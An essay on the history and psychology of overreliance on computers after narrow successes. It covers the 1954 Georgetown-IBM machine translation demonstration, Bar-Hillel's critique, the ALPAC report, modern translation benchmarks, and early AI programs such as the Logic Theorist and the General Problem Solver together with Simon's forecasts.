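# Overreliance on computers after success on narrow problems

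## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Overreliance on a computer means using or believing its output more than its accuracy on the task justifies. Engineers and psychologists have worried about it since at least the 1960s. One long-standing claim about its cause is that people see a computer succeed at something narrow, come to treat it as able to solve everything, and then take its partial results for complete solutions. According to this claim, both scientists and the public do this even while they know the machine's limits.

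The claim has two steps, and either can occur without the other. The first is extrapolation, in which a person infers from narrow success (good performance on one well-defined problem or a small set of them) that the machine will succeed on other or wider problems. The second is acceptance, in which a person treats a machine's output as a complete solution without checking what it leaves out. An investor may expect a translation program to master every language within five years and still pay someone to check each page. A clerk may pass on a payroll program's figures unread and have no opinion about what else computers can do. The clause about awareness is the oddest part of the claim and the hardest to establish, but without it the claim would describe ordinary ignorance, which a good manual might correct.

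People learn what a tool is good for by reasoning from the jobs it has done to the jobs it might do. Sometimes that reasoning is right, so extrapolation is not an error in itself.

A correct output can still be a partial result. Suppose a traveller has to cross a mountain range on a January night and wants the safest road. A route planner searches its map and returns the shortest one, over a high pass. The answer is correct, as anyone can confirm by adding up the distances, but it settles only the length of the journey. The whole problem, meaning what the traveller wants solved, including the parts nobody has stated precisely, also involves ice, unlit bends and the chance of finding help after a breakdown. A traveller who sets off without asking about the ice has taken the acceptance step, and may have done so knowing that the planner has no data on ice.

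### Well-defined and ill-structured problems

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, examined the distinction behind this example. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, gave six marks of what he called a well structured problem:

1. A definite test exists for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. At least one "problem space", a formal representation of possible situations, has room for the starting point, the goal and everything the solver may pass through on the way.
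3. The same kind of representation covers the moves, including moves the solver might consider but may not make.
4. It also covers whatever the solver can learn about the problem.
5. Where solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the representation matches the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
6. All this takes only a practicable amount of computation.

A problem is ill-structured to the extent that it fails these conditions. In short, a well-defined problem has a stated goal, stated allowed moves and a test for whether it is solved. Finding the shortest route on a map is a well-defined problem. Crossing the mountains safely fails Simon's first condition because nobody has decided how many extra kilometres a safer road is worth, and the fifth because the map omits the weather.

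Simon doubted that many real problems are well structured, and he thought even chess was a doubtful case. In principle every chess position has a best move, but no program of the time could compute it. Programs maximised an approximate score instead, and the move with the highest score could be far from the move that wins the game. He concluded that definiteness of structure "is largely an illusion", which arises when people confuse an idealised problem, set for a solver with unlimited power, with the actual problem facing a solver with limited power.

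Simon's account of an architect designing a house comes closer to the acceptance step. The architect starts with almost no fixed criteria and makes progress by carving out pieces, such as the heating system, that are definite enough to solve. Each piece may be solved well, but the architect tends to neglect the links between them, so a later decision can undo an earlier one. The finished design can then violate a requirement that an earlier version met, and Simon added that the architect may or may not notice.

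Simon, though, used the same analysis to support extrapolation. If an architect handles an ill-structured problem by solving a series of well-defined ones and retrieving new considerations from memory in between, he reasoned, then a computer with a large enough memory might do the same. He saw no reason to think that artificial intelligence needed any fundamentally new kind of mechanism. He gave an argument for this extrapolation, whereas the first-step fallacy is to treat early success on an easy part of a project as proof that the same method will finish it.

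### Why a part comes to stand for the whole

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan thought the trouble begins when someone states the problem. Quote Investigator's *Mark Twain?*, a history of the saying about hammers and nails, traces his "law of the instrument" to a 1962 banquet speech and quotes the version in his book *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), in which a small boy given a hammer finds that "everything he encounters needs pounding". Kaplan was criticizing researchers who frame a problem so that it calls for the techniques they are skilled in. On this account, they leave out the parts that do not suit the tool before they start using it, and the result can be flawless for the problem as framed.

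Others soon applied the idea to computers. In a 1963 book on the computer simulation of personality, the psychologist Silvan Tomkins remarked that people who have a machine with storage but no feelings will tend to study memory and problem solving rather than love and hate. In the same volume, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby granted that the computer program "may be our current hammer" but replied that one had to try it, because nobody could judge its value by theorizing alone. His reply is fair, because knowing that people favor a familiar tool does not settle whether the tool suits the problem. Kaplan's law is an observation without an experiment behind it. It also does not depend on the computer having succeeded at anything, since skill and habit are enough to make people overuse a tool.

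The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed a mechanism with more evidence to support it, called attribute substitution. Kahneman explained in his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), that a person who has to judge one attribute of a thing instead judges a related attribute that comes to mind more easily. In one experiment, psychology graduate students read a sketch of a fictitious student, Tom W., and ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each. A separate group ranked the fields by how closely he resembled their typical students. The sketch fitted the smaller fields best, and the students had learned that it rested on unreliable tests, so the sizes of the fields should have mattered most in the ranking by likelihood. Instead, the two rankings correlated at 0.97.

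Another result in the lecture is more directly relevant to demonstrations. College students said how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first, apparently because the students' feelings about dating were still on their minds when they judged their lives as a whole. Similarly, someone who has just watched a computer win a game might judge whether it can solve their own problem by how impressive the win was. None of these experiments involved computers, so this remains a hypothesis.

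Attribute substitution also makes the awareness clause plausible. *Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2002) describes a 1969 survey of 84 people at two psychology meetings, several of whom had written statistics textbooks. The respondents put too much confidence in small samples, although most of them could have worked out the right answers with a quick calculation. Kahneman held that people who substitute one question for another understand the original question but don't notice the switch, and that when they do notice, they correct or drop the judgment. If the same is true of people's judgments about computers, a general warning read a month earlier should do little, while a reminder at the moment of decision should help.

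Kahneman's lecture also contains a small parallel to the acceptance step. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Half of 93 Princeton students got the price of the ball wrong. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but it takes only a few seconds to check that this is wrong, because the bat alone would then cost $1.10.

### Wiener's gadget worshipers

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings, gave an early warning about overreliance on machines in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He described a type of engineer, and of organiser of engineering, whom he called the "gadget worshiper". The gadget worshiper admires the machine for its freedom from human limits of speed and accuracy, and likes a subordinate that never talks back. Wiener also suspected a wish to escape responsibility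 for a dangerous decision by handing it to a device with "a presumed objectivity", though he conceded that this motive was hard to establish in any concrete case. He did not list inflated expectations after narrow success among the motives, so he is not an early source for the whole claim.

Wiener did describe precisely how a correct output can fall short of solving the whole problem. He retold a horror story in which a couple wish on a magic paw for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. He argued that machines would be literal-minded in the same way. A machine that learned to win a war game would pursue victory as its programmers defined it, even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless they had included survival in the definition. He thought the danger was greatest when nobody could inspect the process until it had finished. In medicine, he recommended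 that machines help select what the doctor will use in a diagnosis and that the doctor complete it. He warned that a closed system without the doctor would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths".

Wiener gave no count of gadget worshipers and no study of them, but he described his own policy as equally far from theirs and from that of people who saw only blasphemy in using machines as aids to thought.

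### Overreliance, underreliance and algorithm aversion

Underreliance, the opposite error, means using or believing a machine's output less than its accuracy on the task justifies. Researchers often apply a simpler rule to single answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, counts accepting incorrect advice as overreliance and rejecting correct advice as underreliance. Both are behaviors, whereas trust is an attitude. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload, however they feel about them. Automation bias is narrower than overreliance. It means following an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the aid.

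*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, gives three signs of excessive reliance. The simplest is an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy. If a system is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a user accepts 95 of its suggestions, at least 15 of those were wrong. But a user who accepts exactly 80 could still be accepting all 20 wrong suggestions and only 60 of the right ones, so the second sign is a higher acceptance rate for wrong suggestions than for right ones. The third is accepting advice that would spoil a correct judgment more often than advice that would fix a mistaken one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) adds that a test of catching errors must also measure whether people leave correct output alone, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would score well.

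These measures all depend on an answer being right or wrong. None of them would detect the traveller's mistake, because the route planner's answer was right. Detecting it requires comparing the output with the whole problem, which nobody has written down.

Any account of overreliance must also be consistent with evidence of the opposite tendency. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. It gives the example of a driver who thinks little of having picked a slow route but loses faith in a satnav that makes the same mistake. In five studies, participants forecast how well business students had done or how US states ranked by airline passengers, and then chose whether to stake a bonus on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. Before choosing, some had seen the model's results, some the human's, some both and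 some neither. The model was better throughout, and on the airline task the humans' average error was nearly twice as large. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not, even though 83 per cent of those who saw both had seen the model do better.

This seems to conflict with the claim, which implies that trust grows with exposure to a capable machine. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because participants saw the model's misses next to the true answers, whereas the audience at a demonstration may see only hits. Dietvorst and colleagues also expected that a model with perfect forecasts would win people over. The participants' initial confidence is a bigger problem for the claim. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale and in themselves at 2.70. They had read that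 thoughtful analysts built the model, but they had not seen it succeed at anything. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) caution that Dietvorst and colleagues' paper concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err, though other researchers have cited it as a finding about how often people use algorithms in general.

### What would support the claim, and what would count against it

Good evidence for the claim would show that people's trust in a machine rises after they see it succeed, and rises more than among people who didn't. The trust would have to extend to tasks very unlike the original one, so that someone impressed by a chess program became more willing to accept a computer's figures on a tax return. It would also have to persist after a plain warning about the machine's limits, and lead people to use the output without looking for what it omits.

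The claim is weaker if trust was already high before any demonstration, if people extend that trust only to closely similar tasks, or if a warning is enough to make them check. An episode in which people did not know the computer's limits, perhaps because a seller had hidden them, counts against the part of the claim that says people knew, even if the episode fits the rest. If the machine later did the wider job, the extrapolation was correct, even if people had little reason for it at the time.

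Few sources supply all of this at once. An excited newspaper article shows the extrapolation step at most. Evidence of acceptance could instead be a contract, a check that someone stopped making or a question that researchers stopped asking. Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute, since Raees and Papangelis found that they do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Twenty of the 22 studies in their review tested novices, so evidence for the part of the claim about scientists must come largely from the historical record.

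That record overrepresents failures. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents, and found that overreliance had made up a sustained share of them over the past decade. But nobody files an incident report when a person trusts a machine beyond its proven range and it performs well. Those cases should be counted too, as should cases where people rejected a machine that would have served them better.

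## Machine translation, from the 1954 demonstration to the 1966 report

On 7 January 1954, at its New York headquarters, IBM showed reporters a computer translating Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards in Roman letters, and within seconds the machine printed lines such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The story was on the front page of the *New York Times* the next morning. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the historian Hutchins considers the demonstration the first non-numerical use of computers that most people had heard of.

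IBM had built the system with Georgetown University in Washington, where Leon Dostert ran the language institute. Dostert, who had organised the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and came away convinced that the field needed an experiment "limited in scope but significant in terms of broader implications". His colleague Paul Garvin did the linguistic work, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed the system. It had a vocabulary of 250 items (whole words, stems and endings) and six rules. Dostert and Garvin chose more than sixty sentences for the demonstration in advance, most of them about organic chemistry and the rest on general subjects.

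### One sentence, step by step

Each dictionary entry gave one or two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The first code determined which rule the program applied, and the rules attached to neighbouring entries used the other two as signals. One rule swapped two words, so that the Russian "general major" became "major general". Four rules chose between two English equivalents by checking a nearby entry, and one copied the first equivalent.

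Hutchins traces the program's path through a sentence that the newspapers liked, *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*:

1. *Vyelyichyina* has one equivalent, "magnitude", and the program copies it out.
2. The program splits *ugla* into the stem *ugl-*, which can mean "coal" or "angle", and the ending *-a*. The stem's first code is 121, so the program checks the second code of the next entry, where 221 would select the first meaning and 222 the second. The ending *-a* carries 222, so the program picks "angle".
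3. The ending *-a* can become "of" or nothing. Its first code, 131, sends the program back to look for the number 23 in the entry before. It isn't there, so the program picks "of" and reverses the order, which gives "of angle".
4. *Opryedyelyayetsya* has one equivalent, "is determined".
5. The stem *otnoshyenyi-* can become "relation" or "the relation". The program looks ahead for the number 25, finds it in the ending of the next word, and picks "the relation". The ending *-yem* adds "by" in front.
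6. *Dlyini* and *dugi* each consist of a stem with one meaning and an ending that becomes "of", so they come out as "of length" and "of arc".
7. *K* can mean "to" or "for", and a 221 on the stem of *radyiusu* selects "to". The ending of *radyiusu* would add a second "to", but the program finds a 23 in the entry for *k* and leaves it out.

The printer then produced "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

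### What the choice of sentences left out

Reporters were impressed that the program could choose between "coal" and "angle", but it only had to match an ending, because Russian has separate words for the two and their endings differ in this sentence. The verb *yavlyayetsya* was harder because it has many English translations. Garvin allowed two, "appears" and "constitutes", and the program chose between them by a code on the preceding word. The name Vladimir carried the code for "appears", which gave "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", while the word for "law" carried the code for "constitutes". Russians also use this verb to say that a man is the director of something, and if the man was Vladimir, the program would have wrongly chosen "appears".

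Most of the other difficulties of Russian never came up. The sentences included no questions, negatives or compound sentences, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no word for "the" or "a", so a translator has to decide where English needs one, but Garvin picked sentences whose translations needed very few. No word had more than two English equivalents. A Russian case ending can call for any of several English prepositions, but the program either added none or used the one Garvin thought most frequent.

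Members of the Georgetown group later denied rigging the demonstration. Hutchins accepts this for the chemistry sentences, because with a bigger dictionary the program could have translated others with the same patterns, such as "They produce starch out of potatoes". But the general sentences depended on entries made only for them. Newspapers preferred to quote the general sentences, which their readers could judge more easily, so the public mostly saw the output that was the poorest guide to what else the system could do.

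### What people expected

Dostert forecast that in "five, perhaps three" years electronic translation might well be achieved in important fields of several languages. He also said 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Cuthbert Hurd, who headed IBM's side of the project, expected a special translating machine within three to five years.

In the press release that carried his forecast, Dostert also said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. He called the system a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. The comparison acknowledged that the work was at an early stage, but it also implied that much more would follow, as it had in aviation. IBM added that translating even this small part of the two languages had taken two and a half times as many instructions as simulating the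 flight of a guided missile, but very few reporters mentioned this.

The *Christian Science Monitor* reported that IBM and Georgetown expected that, within a few years, a number of electronic brains would be translating all languages "with equal aplomb and dispatch". The *New York Times* saw no foreseeable limit to the number of words or languages the machine could handle. The *New York Herald Tribune* predicted that the machine would eventually cope with a sentence about a woman who taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework, though Hutchins suspects that the reporter made this prediction himself. Some writers were more careful. A *Monitor* editorial a week later pointed out that 250 words were a long way from the several hundred thousand in a language.

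Consistent with the claim, reporters who repeated the forecasts or added their own knew the system had limits, since all the reports mentioned its 250 words and six rules. But the limit they knew about was the system's size, and a small dictionary looks like a problem that more work would fix. Few reports explained how the program operated, so most readers had no way to learn that Garvin had fitted the codes to the sentences.

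Dostert did know the experiment's limits, but a year later he still wrote that it had produced "spontaneous, authentic, and clear translation" and had not confirmed any need for human editing. He is the clearest example in this episode of someone who extrapolated despite knowing the limits. However, Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, thinks that attracting research funds was probably Dostert's more important aim, in which case the forecast may have been partly a sales pitch.

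Other researchers in the field dismissed the demonstration. They disliked the publicity and underestimated Garvin's rules, thinking that the English sentences must have been stored whole in the computer's memory. Georgetown got no official support for further work until June 1956, after Soviet scientists had read about the demonstration and built a similar system. The enlarged Georgetown team then studied the 1954 codes for a few months and abandoned that approach.

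### Bar-Hillel's argument

In 1951, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who would later name the first-step fallacy, became the first person appointed to work on machine translation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He visited most of the American research groups in late 1958. Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* that the field had grown from about three full-time workers and $10,000 a year in 1952 to between 200 and 250 workers and $3 million in 1958. Early progress had convinced many of them that a working system was "just around the corner". Bar-Hillel called this an illusion. Researchers had solved many problems quickly, he wrote, but those were the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard.

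Bar-Hillel's best-known argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). His example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story in which a child called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. He assumed that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Any competent reader picks the enclosure at once, but he claimed that no existing or imaginable program could.

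Bar-Hillel argued that readers can tell which meaning of "pen" is intended because they know how big things are. A toy box fits into a playpen but not into a fountain pen, and no dictionary or translation program of the time contained that fact. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that looking at enough words on either side of any word makes its meaning clear. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the surrounding words. A program that went only by a word's neighbours would treat "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" alike, since the neighbours are the same.

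Colleagues usually answered that one could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought this would require a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people know endlessly many facts that nobody has stored. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine infer the right ones at the right moment.

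Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. His conclusion required only that they occur sometimes. If they do, anyone who promises translations as good as a qualified translator's has to employ a post-editor, a person who corrects the machine's output.

He also explained why the remaining work looked so small. A Russian sentence of twenty words, most of them with several possible translations, can have a few tens of thousands of English versions. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three translations each, 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 versions remain. The program has eliminated more than 99 per cent of the versions, but the last four words may need something it lacks altogether. Checking an ending is enough for *ugla*, and more rules of the same kind would deal with many similar words, but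 they would never supply the size of a playpen. Bar-Hillel borrowed the phrase "80% fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that a little more effort would remove the remaining versions. He expected the last 20 per cent to take many times the effort of the first 80, and thought that a few per cent could never be achieved.

Bar-Hillel also worried that readers would accept wrong translations. Some groups proposed that the machine always print the most likely translation, so that the text would read smoothly and be right about 95 per cent of the time. He thought this was dangerous because a reader gets few clues that a smooth sentence is wrong and might act on it. Specialised glossaries carried a similar risk. If a Russian word almost always has one meaning in chemistry papers, the glossary will give that meaning in the rare paper where it is wrong, and even a post-editor may not notice. He preferred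 output that showed several possible translations wherever the machine could not determine the right one.

Bar-Hillel also distrusted demonstrations. One Georgetown group had recently claimed fully automatic, high-quality translation of Russian chemistry, but had shown its system mostly on text it had prepared. On a passage the group had only partly prepared, the output was sometimes ungrammatical and contained one or two serious errors, according to someone who compared it with the Russian for Bar-Hillel. He said such a claim could be tested fairly by letting outsiders choose a large and varied body of text or by publishing the whole program, but the 1954 demonstration had done neither.

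Bar-Hillel wanted machines to translate, but he complained that the hope of full automation had persuaded researchers and their sponsors to turn down what was already possible, a partnership of machine and post-editor, while they waited for "the real thing". This fits badly with the claim that people took partial results for complete solutions. The sponsors had extrapolated, but they considered the partial result too incomplete to be worth having. Oettinger (1963), a Harvard researcher who broadly agreed with Bar-Hillel, blamed over-zealous propagandists and the "wishful thinking of potential users", which suggests that people believed in the complete solution partly because they wanted it.

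The argument is weakest in its use of the word "imaginable". Bar-Hillel gave good reasons to think that translation needs knowledge of the world, but his evidence that machines could never have this knowledge was that nobody had yet proposed a way to give it to them. Elsewhere in the survey, he wrote that only machines able to learn, in a sophisticated sense, could ever translate consistently well.

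### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the three main American sponsors, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation, had the National Academy of Sciences form the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it, and Oettinger was a member. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), used "machine translation" to mean useful output without human editing. The report concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect".

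The psychologist John Carroll, a member of the committee, ran an experiment to measure the quality of human and machine translations. ALPAC concluded that readers could make out most of the raw machine output, but it was slow to read and sometimes misleading or wrong. It also cited a 1965 study of how well people read Russian documents in three versions: a human translation, the raw output of the US Air Force's system, and the same output after post-editing. The table shows how much worse readers did with each machine version than with the human translation.

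| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

ALPAC printed samples of four systems' translations of an article about space biology. In one, cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics", and in another, the guinea pigs became "maritime piglets".

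Machine translation saved little time or money. The average document took 109 days to pass through the Air Force's system, mostly because of post-editing, production and queues, while a government service that used freelance translators guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. Translating a thousand Russian words cost $36 by machine with post-editing, $40 with the Air Force's own translators and $33 with outside contractors. The freelance service charged $16 per thousand English words, and experts judged its translations better. When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, it had to add post-editing, and the result took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

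In its 1966 report, ALPAC wondered why the Air Force paid more for machine translations that were worse than human ones. The Air Force relied too much on machine translation, but it did not accept the output uncritically, since it also paid people to correct it.

The committee also doubted that there was a problem to solve. The freelance service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. ALPAC recommended work on evaluating translations, speeding up human translators and giving them better reference works and machine aids. It admired a system in Mannheim, Germany, that printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document. In a small test there, translators took 66 per cent longer on average without the glossary and made a third fewer errors with it. In a separate statement, Pierce asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for research on computers and language,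 and warned that small-scale experiments had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

The report made the same point about the 1954 demonstration by printing eleven of the Georgetown sentences after its samples of newer machine translations. The old sentences read better than the new ones, and ALPAC called them "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers the comparison a major flaw, because the newer systems were general ones translating unprepared text, and two were still experimental, while the 1954 system was built for a fixed list of sentences. The comparison is an unfair measure of ten years' progress, but it does show how little anyone could have learned from the demonstration about translating an ordinary article.

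More broadly, Hutchins objects that ALPAC considered only the needs of American scientists and government agencies, mainly for translation from Russian into English, and ignored businesses and every other pair of languages. A shortage of work for Russian translators in Washington was not evidence of how much translation was needed in Europe or Japan, where research continued. He also thinks the committee described post-editing too negatively. In its own trial, eight translators found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier and six found it about the same, but the body of the report quoted at length one translator who disliked it.

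Substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years, although several projects had ended before the report appeared and a few continued after it. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that "the bloom is now off the rose". Hutchins recalls that people came to keep quiet about an interest in machine translation, and that the public took the report to mean machine translation was hopeless. ALPAC had been more guarded, judging quick success very unlikely but supporting continued research for the sake of science. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. Yngve said no one knew how soon researchers would acquire the knowledge they needed.

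### Machine translation now

The field's annual conference runs a competition in which professional annotators judge translations that are not limited to prepared sentences. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems and 15 language pairs with human evaluation. Human translations reached the top-ranked group in only six of the 15 pairs, so at least one machine ranked above the human translator in the other nine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, beating the other systems in 14 pairs. The organisers had looked for difficult texts because systems had become too good for the old ones.

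Gemini is a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text, and most of the competitors also built on such models. Dostert was right that machines could translate, but his forecast was wrong by decades, and the method that worked was learning from text rather than adding more hand-written rules and codes. Bar-Hillel was right about those rules but wrong that high-quality automatic translation was unattainable "altogether". A language model learns a great deal about boxes and playpens from its training text, so nobody had to write the encyclopedia that he thought impossible.

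ALPAC thought machines were probably unsuitable for translating literature. In the 2025 competition, literary texts were the easiest to translate. Transcribed speech was the hardest, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. The organisers had filtered the speech, news and social media texts for difficulty but not the literary ones, so the ranking partly reflects how they chose the texts.

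The best systems still have trouble with non-standard writing, specialised terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender. Automatic scores can also be misleading. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but the human judges placed it considerably below the best systems.

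## Early problem-solving programs and the first-step fallacy

In 1955, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work at the RAND Corporation in California on a program that proved theorems in logic. Some people regard this program, the Logic Theorist, as the first artificial intelligence program. Its success encouraged Simon to make several well-known forecasts about computers, which started a dispute about how far early success is evidence of later progress.

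### The Logic Theorist

The program worked on chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived the logic of "not", "or" and "implies" from five axioms. It started from the theorem it had to prove and searched for a way back to something it already had, using three methods:

- Substitution: put other expressions in place of the letters in a known theorem, and see whether the result is the target.
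- Detachment: to prove q, find a known theorem of the form "p implies q" and prove p instead.
- Chaining: to prove "p implies r", find a known theorem "p implies q" and prove "q implies r", or the other way round.

Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, repaired and ran the code of two versions, from 1956 and 1963. After a few rewritings that led nowhere, the 1963 version proved Theorem 2.55 as follows, with an arrow for "implies":

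1. The target is not-p → ((p or q) → q). In words, if p is false, then whenever "p or q" is true, q is true.
2. Theorem 2.53 is (p or q) → (not-p → q). The program replaces the letter q with the whole expression (p or q) → q. The part after the theorem's main arrow is now the target.
3. By detachment, the program has to prove only the part before that arrow, which is p or ((p or q) → q).
4. That is Theorem 2.25, which is already on its list.

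At first no computer could run the program, so Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students acted out its parts by hand. In January 1956 he told a class that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. He had seen the method work on paper, but his confidence could not have come from watching a computer succeed, because the first proof by a machine came in August.

In May 1956, Newell and Simon reported that the hand simulations suggested the program would prove the theorems of chapter two. On RAND's computer it proved 38 of the first 52, so even extrapolating from part of a chapter to the rest was too optimistic. Moews later gave the same 52 theorems to the 1956 version, which had probably never run on a computer before, and it proved 40. Both times, the program could use every earlier theorem in the book, including those it had failed to prove.

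The Logic Theorist also found a shorter proof of Theorem 2.85 than the one in *Principia Mathematica*, and Russell was delighted when Simon showed it to him. However, Moews and Shrager found that the 1956 version could recognise that a proof existed but could not assemble or print the steps.

### The General Problem Solver

By 1959 the same three researchers had written the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they meant to be less specialised. It used means-ends analysis, in which the program compared the present state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that reduced differences of that kind. If the action wasn't possible yet, the program made whatever the action required into a new goal and started again.

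Suppose that a parcel is on a high shelf in a garage, the ladder is in a locked shed, and the key to the shed hangs in the kitchen. A program of this type would reason like this:

1. The parcel is too high. Climbing a ladder reduces differences in height, but the ladder has to be in the garage.
2. The ladder is in the wrong place. Carrying it would fix that, but the shed has to be open.
3. The shed is locked. The key would open it, but someone has to be holding the key.
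4. The key is on its hook. Nothing prevents anyone from picking it up, so the program picks up the key, opens the shed, carries the ladder and fetches the parcel.

The person who sets the puzzle must list the objects and the possible actions, and state which action reduces which difference. This gives the program a well-defined problem, but its solution cannot include borrowing a neighbour's ladder or leaving the parcel for later, because neither is on the list.

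GPS solved the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, who have to cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries, and others of similar difficulty. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) granted that it could solve such problems when given a beginning, an end and rules for getting from one to the other, but he thought that people did the harder part before the program started. In one planning program for logic problems, Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones, which Dreyfus considered the step that took insight.

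Newell and Simon also offered GPS as a theory of human thinking. They asked a person to talk aloud while solving a logic problem and compared the transcript with the program's steps. At one point the person realised that he should have applied a rule to only one side of an expression, and went back to correct the mistake. Nothing in GPS corresponded to this. Newell and Simon listed five such discrepancies, yet concluded that their work provided a general framework for understanding how people solve problems. Dreyfus objected that Galileo could not have announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects.

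This is the closest the founders of the field came to the acceptance step. They knew exactly where their partial fit failed, yet they drew a conclusion about free human behavior in general. But elsewhere in 1961 they called the evidence "fragmentary" and described GPS as a good first approximation to certain kinds of thinking, so they did not consistently treat the theory as finished.

### Simon's forecasts

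In a November 1957 talk, Simon said there were now machines that think, learn and create. He expected their abilities to grow until, "in a visible future", they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He also made four forecasts for the next ten years.

| Forecast for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997, though his title was not at stake |
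| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s |
| Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | There is no agreed date; in the 1990s some listeners mistook pieces by David Cope's program for Bach's |
| Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | This has not happened, although psychologists do write some theories as programs |

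When Simon's forecast about a theorem came true depends on which theorems count as important and how much of the work the computer must do itself. In 1976 mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, but they devised the proof and the computer checked the cases. By 2026 computers were proving theorems that mathematicians had pursued for decades. Even if the 1976 proof counts, the forecasts that came true were at least nine years late, and the chess forecast was 30 years late.

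His broader forecast is harder to judge because "a visible future" has no date. In 1960 he gave one, saying that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That prediction had plainly failed by 1980, and *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) includes it among the field's overconfident predictions.

In Dreyfus's account of early chess programs, researchers' confidence rose with narrow success. In 1955 Newell thought no one could predict whether his ideas for playing chess would work. The next year a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a reduced board, and in 1957 another played two passable amateur games on a full board. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon admitted that their own chess program was "not yet fully debugged". That year they also wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give computers enough power to prove important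 theorems and compose music. Two years later their program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

These researchers closely fit the first half of the claim, including the part about awareness, since they had written down the program's faults themselves. But they did not mistake the program for a finished chess player, since by 1963 they described its play and that of its rivals as mediocre.

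Not every founder shared their optimism. John McCarthy, who coined the name "artificial intelligence", proposed in 1958 to give programs common sense. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) recalled that this had seemed difficult even then, so he had always thought the field would probably be hard.

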